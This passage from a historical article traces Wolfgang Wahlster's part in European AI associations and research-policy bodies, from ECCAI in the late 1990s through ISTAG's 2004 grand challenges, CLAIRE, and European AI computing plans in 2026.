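The minutes of the four assemblies from 1997 to 2000 record no result from this work. They mention no meeting with the Commission, submission to it or change in a funding programme. Minutes are only summaries, and informal contacts could easily have gone unrecorded. But in 1999 the secretary noted that the agenda items covered everything in the chairman's annual report that he had not already summarized, and neither the summary nor those items include any achievement in Brussels. ECCAI probably would not have omitted a success there, since it recorded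 details as minor as the price of its proceedings. At their first breakfast in Stockholm, the new Fellows set up discussion groups on relations with AAAI, the methodology of AI and their own future activities, but none on European research policy.

Wahlster's time on the board ended at the assembly in Berlin on 23 August 2000 because the statutes limited service to four years. He left ECCAI in good financial shape, and the organizers of that week's conference expected a surplus of more than 30,000 euros. Van Marcke presented a plan to involve industry more closely, and the delegates approved its general direction after a short discussion.

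According to ECCAI's minutes, the assembly thanked Wahlster for his leadership and for 18 years of service. That would date his involvement to ECCAI's founding, in which he has no known role. He may have had a minor one, or the figure may be too high. Ulrich Furbach, who had often represented the German society, was one of the three new board members. Rob Milne of Britain, who had served on the board under Wahlster, was president by 2002, according to ECCAI (2002).

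## From the associations to European research policy, 2000–2026

Wahlster was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in 2000, according to DFKI, so the post overlapped with his last months at ECCAI. He had co-chaired the programme of ACL's 1997 conference in Madrid, and from 1993 to 2000 he led Verbmobil, a speech translation project. In 2001 the German president awarded him the German Future Prize for his work on language technology and user interfaces.

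Wahlster's ACL presidency is less well documented than any of his other association posts. DFKI gives only the year, and no minutes or policy statements from his term have turned up. ACL is an international society with no particular reason to lobby for European research. After 2000, Wahlster took part in European policy through bodies that advised on research funding or spent it.

### Three European bodies

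From 2003 to 2010 Wahlster was the German representative on the Information Society Technologies Advisory Group (ISTAG). The Commission set it up as a think-tank of leading researchers and technology officers, according to ISTAG (2009). It made recommendations on trends in information technology and gave detailed feedback on the Framework Programme and its work programmes. ISTAG could therefore influence the Commission's plans but not approve them or award grants. DFKI's description of it as the "highest advisory panel" for computing research programmes may be accurate about its access, but it overstates the group's power.

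In 2009 he also joined the executive steering board of EIT ICT Labs, later renamed EIT Digital, as the representative of German academia. DFKI's biography lists this post twice, with end dates of 2017 and 2018. The European Institute of Innovation and Technology (EIT) is an EU body that gives grants to partnerships of companies, universities and research institutes, and EIT ICT Labs was its partnership for digital technology. The board probably helped decide how the partnership used its grant, which would make this the only one of the three posts with direct influence over spending. But the partnership funded student training and start-ups as well as research, and there is no evidence of which decisions Wahlster influenced.

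In 2012 he became chair of the international scientific advisory board of the Future Internet Public-Private Partnership, a Commission programme to develop internet technology with industry. Judging by its name, the board only gave advice. DFKI's biography still lists the post as current, but that entry is probably out of date.

None of the three bodies dealt only with AI. Wahlster also advised the German government from 2006 to 2014, and in that role he proposed his best-known policy idea, Industrie 4.0, in 2010. DFKI calls him the "scientific father" of this plan to connect factory machines and products in digital networks.

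### The grand challenges of 2004

The best evidence of what Wahlster wanted from Brussels is ISTAG's *Grand Challenges in the Evolution of the Information Society* (2004). The Commission requested the report while preparing the seventh Framework Programme, so it had an official audience, unlike the report Wahlster had suggested to ECCAI in 1994. He chaired the working group of six ISTAG members and five other experts, including Erik Sandewall, who had founded the journal ETAI with ECCAI's support. The group also had a rapporteur, Mark Buchanan, so Wahlster may not have written any given passage himself.

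The report's starting point was that Europe invested too little. It estimated that the United States spent $69 billion on research and development in information and communication technology in 2003, or 0.65% of GDP, while Europe spent $28 billion, or 0.27%. Public funding was $11.7 billion in the United States and $5.1 billion in the EU. The group concluded that Europe would have to double its public funding and significantly raise private investment.

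The report puts the ratio of private to public spending at 7.1 in the United States and 5.2 in Europe, but its own totals give about 4.9 and 4.5. By those totals, European companies spent nearly as much per dollar of public money as American ones. This slightly strengthens the case for more public funding if companies invest more when governments do, but the report does not show that they do.

The group argued that money was not enough and that the EU also needed a strategic plan. It wanted projects with goals as concrete as putting a man on the moon or sequencing the human genome. Each had to look about ten years ahead, combine many technologies and allow researchers to measure their progress. It also had to promise new products and businesses in areas where Europe already had expertise. The group left out quantum computing because it expected the benefits to take longer than a decade. It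 chose eleven challenges:

- a car safe enough to eliminate almost all traffic deaths
- a "multilingual companion" that translates speech and documents
- a service robot for care at home
- a computer that monitors and repairs itself
- an "internet police agent" to combat spam, viruses and fraud
- a simulator of diseases for testing medicines
- a searchable digital record of a person's life
- a "communication jacket" that connects its wearer to wireless devices nearby
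- a personal display system that works anywhere
- a small unmanned aircraft for carrying packages
- a shop with smart trolleys and products that answer customers' questions

In one proposal, cars would warn one another by radio, so that a driver would learn about ice two kilometres ahead. Software engineers would have to guarantee that safety-critical programs worked, and a Mercedes S-Class already had more than 50 electronic controllers. The case for the multilingual companion rested partly on the EU's own translation needs. The Commission employed about 1,170 translators, who translated more than 1.3 million pages in 2001, and ten more countries were joining the EU.

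The report set out an agenda for computing as a whole. AI came mainly under "cognitive technologies", one of its eight research areas, though translation, robots and unmanned aircraft all depended on AI.

Several of the choices were close to the members' own work, so the group's judgments of where Europe was strong were not independent. Wahlster had just spent seven years on speech translation. The report also based its case for the smart shop on European strengths in user modelling, plan recognition and adaptive multimodal presentation, all of which Wahlster had worked on. Its section on unmanned aircraft ranked a project at Linköping, Sandewall's university, ahead of anything elsewhere. The Commission presumably wanted experts who knew these fields, and the group also consulted foresight studies from several countries.

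The group acknowledged that it was not its job to decide how the Commission would fund the challenges, but it recommended letting researchers redirect money during a project and having several projects compete on the same challenge. It therefore saw coordination as agreeing on common goals and letting rival teams pursue them. The summary and conclusions contain no cost estimates for any of the eleven challenges.

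Wahlster was still promoting the list a few years later, when he presented ten of its challenges at a symposium in Berlin held by ITEA 2, a European software research programme, according to CORDIS's *Trends in ICT*. The challenge involving unmanned aircraft was no longer included. He also called for research into software that uses less power.

It is much less clear whether the list changed what the EU funded. A later ISTAG working group proposed in *Orientations for Work Programme in FP7* that applied research should focus on "grand socio-economic challenges". The phrase is similar, but it describes social problems rather than particular machines, and Wahlster's part in that proposal is unknown. No evidence has turned up that the Commission adopted the eleven challenges as a programme.

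### CLAIRE

The most ambitious plan for coordinating European AI research came from people other than Wahlster. On 18 June 2018, Holger Hoos of Leiden University, Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University and Philipp Slusallek of DFKI launched the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE). Two months earlier, 25 European countries had promised to cooperate more closely on AI, and the European Commission had followed with a preliminary strategy.

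In *A European Vision for AI*, Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek proposed a network of laboratories across the continent, some of which would become regional centres of excellence. A central hub would have a large computing centre, robotics laboratories, shared datasets and support staff, but no permanent researchers. Scientists would visit for limited periods and then return to their own laboratories, so the hub would not drain them of talent.

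CLAIRE's model was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where researchers from many countries share equipment and agree on which questions to study. CLAIRE would likewise have a regular process for choosing the main research questions and the most promising approaches to them. Hoos and colleagues wanted to start defining "a joint European AI agenda" as soon as possible. They acknowledged that AI depends less than particle physics on a single experimental facility, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

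In a short outline of the plan, CLAIRE expected to need about ten times the budget of an EU Flagship project over at least ten years. Flagships were planned at about €1 billion each, so the plan would have required roughly €10 billion from the EU, national governments and industry.

Wahlster supported CLAIRE. Hoos and colleagues list him among 164 "key supporters" in September 2018, and the launch announcement, DFKI's *600 Experts in Artificial Intelligence Sign a Letter Calling for European Action*, includes a statement from him. He wrote that Europe's goal should be to be the first to turn AI research into products, services and social innovations that benefit its citizens and economy, "not to beat the US and China" in publication statistics.

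Wahlster's endorsement is about putting research to use and does not mention the hub, the CERN model or a joint agenda. He did not found CLAIRE, and the comparison with CERN seems to have come from Slusallek, who had published a position paper on a "CERN for AI" in October 2017. Wahlster was Slusallek's chief executive at the time, and DFKI issued the press release, so he may have helped privately, but there is no direct evidence that he did.

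His statement is missing from *Quotes*, CLAIRE's web page of endorsements, which includes the other seven from the same section of the launch announcement. The reason is unknown, and the omission does not show that he changed his mind. The page also includes Wolfgang Bibel, ECCAI's first chair, who calls the plan "a decades-old dream of the European AI community".

DFKI continued its support by opening CLAIRE's German office in Saarbrücken in April 2019, with three employees. Silke Balzert-Walter headed the office, whose tasks included supporting Slusallek in his work for CLAIRE. Wahlster's time as DFKI's chief executive ended that year, and the announcement of the office does not mention him.

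EurAI, ECCAI's successor, had a clearer role. According to CLAIRE, it sent an official letter of support, as did AAAI, nine European governments and more than 30 scientific associations. The signatories included 102 EurAI Fellows and nine current or former EurAI presidents, according to the launch announcement. The Fellows programme, which Wahlster's board had started in 1999, thus gave the organizers an easy way to show that senior researchers supported them.

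CLAIRE, later renamed CAIRNE, became an international non-profit association under Belgian law in January 2020. The next month it welcomed the Commission's new plan for AI, which it thought had adopted all the key parts of its vision, according to DFKI's *CLAIRE, the world's largest network for artificial intelligence research*.

CLAIRE had changed its assessment by June 2023. In *AI made in Europe*, it wrote that investment in European AI had "mostly failed" and that Europe still lacked the computing infrastructure to lead in the field. It blamed many fairly small investments, made in the mistaken belief that coordinating them would produce large effects. In CLAIRE's view, Europe had coordinated its research to some extent but had not concentrated enough money in one place. CLAIRE was not a neutral observer, since it had been asking for a central facility for five years. Hoos and Irgens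 prepared the statement with five contributors, including Slusallek but not Wahlster.

### Wahlster since 2018

No later statement by Wahlster on European AI funding or coordination has been found. His known policy work in these years was mostly in Germany. He sat on the federal government's Data Ethics Commission in 2018 and 2019. He also headed the steering group for a national roadmap on AI standards, according to his profile at hessian.AI, a research centre in the state of Hesse. National proposals can contribute to European standards, but it is unclear what he wanted from those standards.

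In October 2026, Wahlster appeared in a video from the Learning Systems Platform on the history, strengths and prospects of AI research in Germany. The announcement by idw (2026), a German science news service, does not mention European coordination. The German research ministry launched the platform in 2017, and Wahlster is on its steering committee, according to DFKI's *Learning Systems Platform*.

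Wahlster also remained active at the associations' conferences. When IJCAI and ECAI met jointly in Bremen in August 2026, he helped organize a public panel, "New Directions for Safe AI Agents", according to IJCAI's *Outreach*. Agents are AI systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. He also spoke on the panel, alongside people from Google, Red Hat and the computing society ACM. GI's *IJCAI 2026* (2026) reported that they discussed trust, open-source approaches to safety and how governance could keep up with the technology. It summarized the discussion as a whole, so his own position is not known.

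The panel was connected to a workshop drafting a roadmap for trustworthy agents, but the conference itself "does not adopt political resolutions", according to DFKI's *Bremen Takes Center Stage in Global AI Research* (2026). No role for Wahlster at the 2025 conferences has been found.

In a media brief for the Bremen conference, IJCAI (2026) wrote that Wahlster is widely regarded as "a founding architect of modern German AI infrastructure". This is generous praise from a conference that DFKI was helping to organize, but even this praise is limited to German AI. Holger Hoos, one of CLAIRE's founders, was EurAI president at the time of the conference, an office Wahlster had left in 2000.

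### European coordination in late 2026

Europe now has larger plans for shared computing than for a shared research agenda. On 13 November 2026 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in Dublin that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). That is about three times the roughly €10 billion implied by CLAIRE's outline, which was also meant to cover fellowships and research projects. In October Germany announced its own deal with the American chipmaker Nvidia, reportedly worth hundreds of millions of euros. Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026), in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, generally thought it sensible but no substitute for European hardware and software. In September a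 group of economists, politicians and AI specialists called for faster action, warning that the EU could become irrevocably dependent on a few foreign governments and individuals, according to trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). At the end of November the EU's own AI envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, as Euronews' *EU-KI-Gesandter* (2026) reported.
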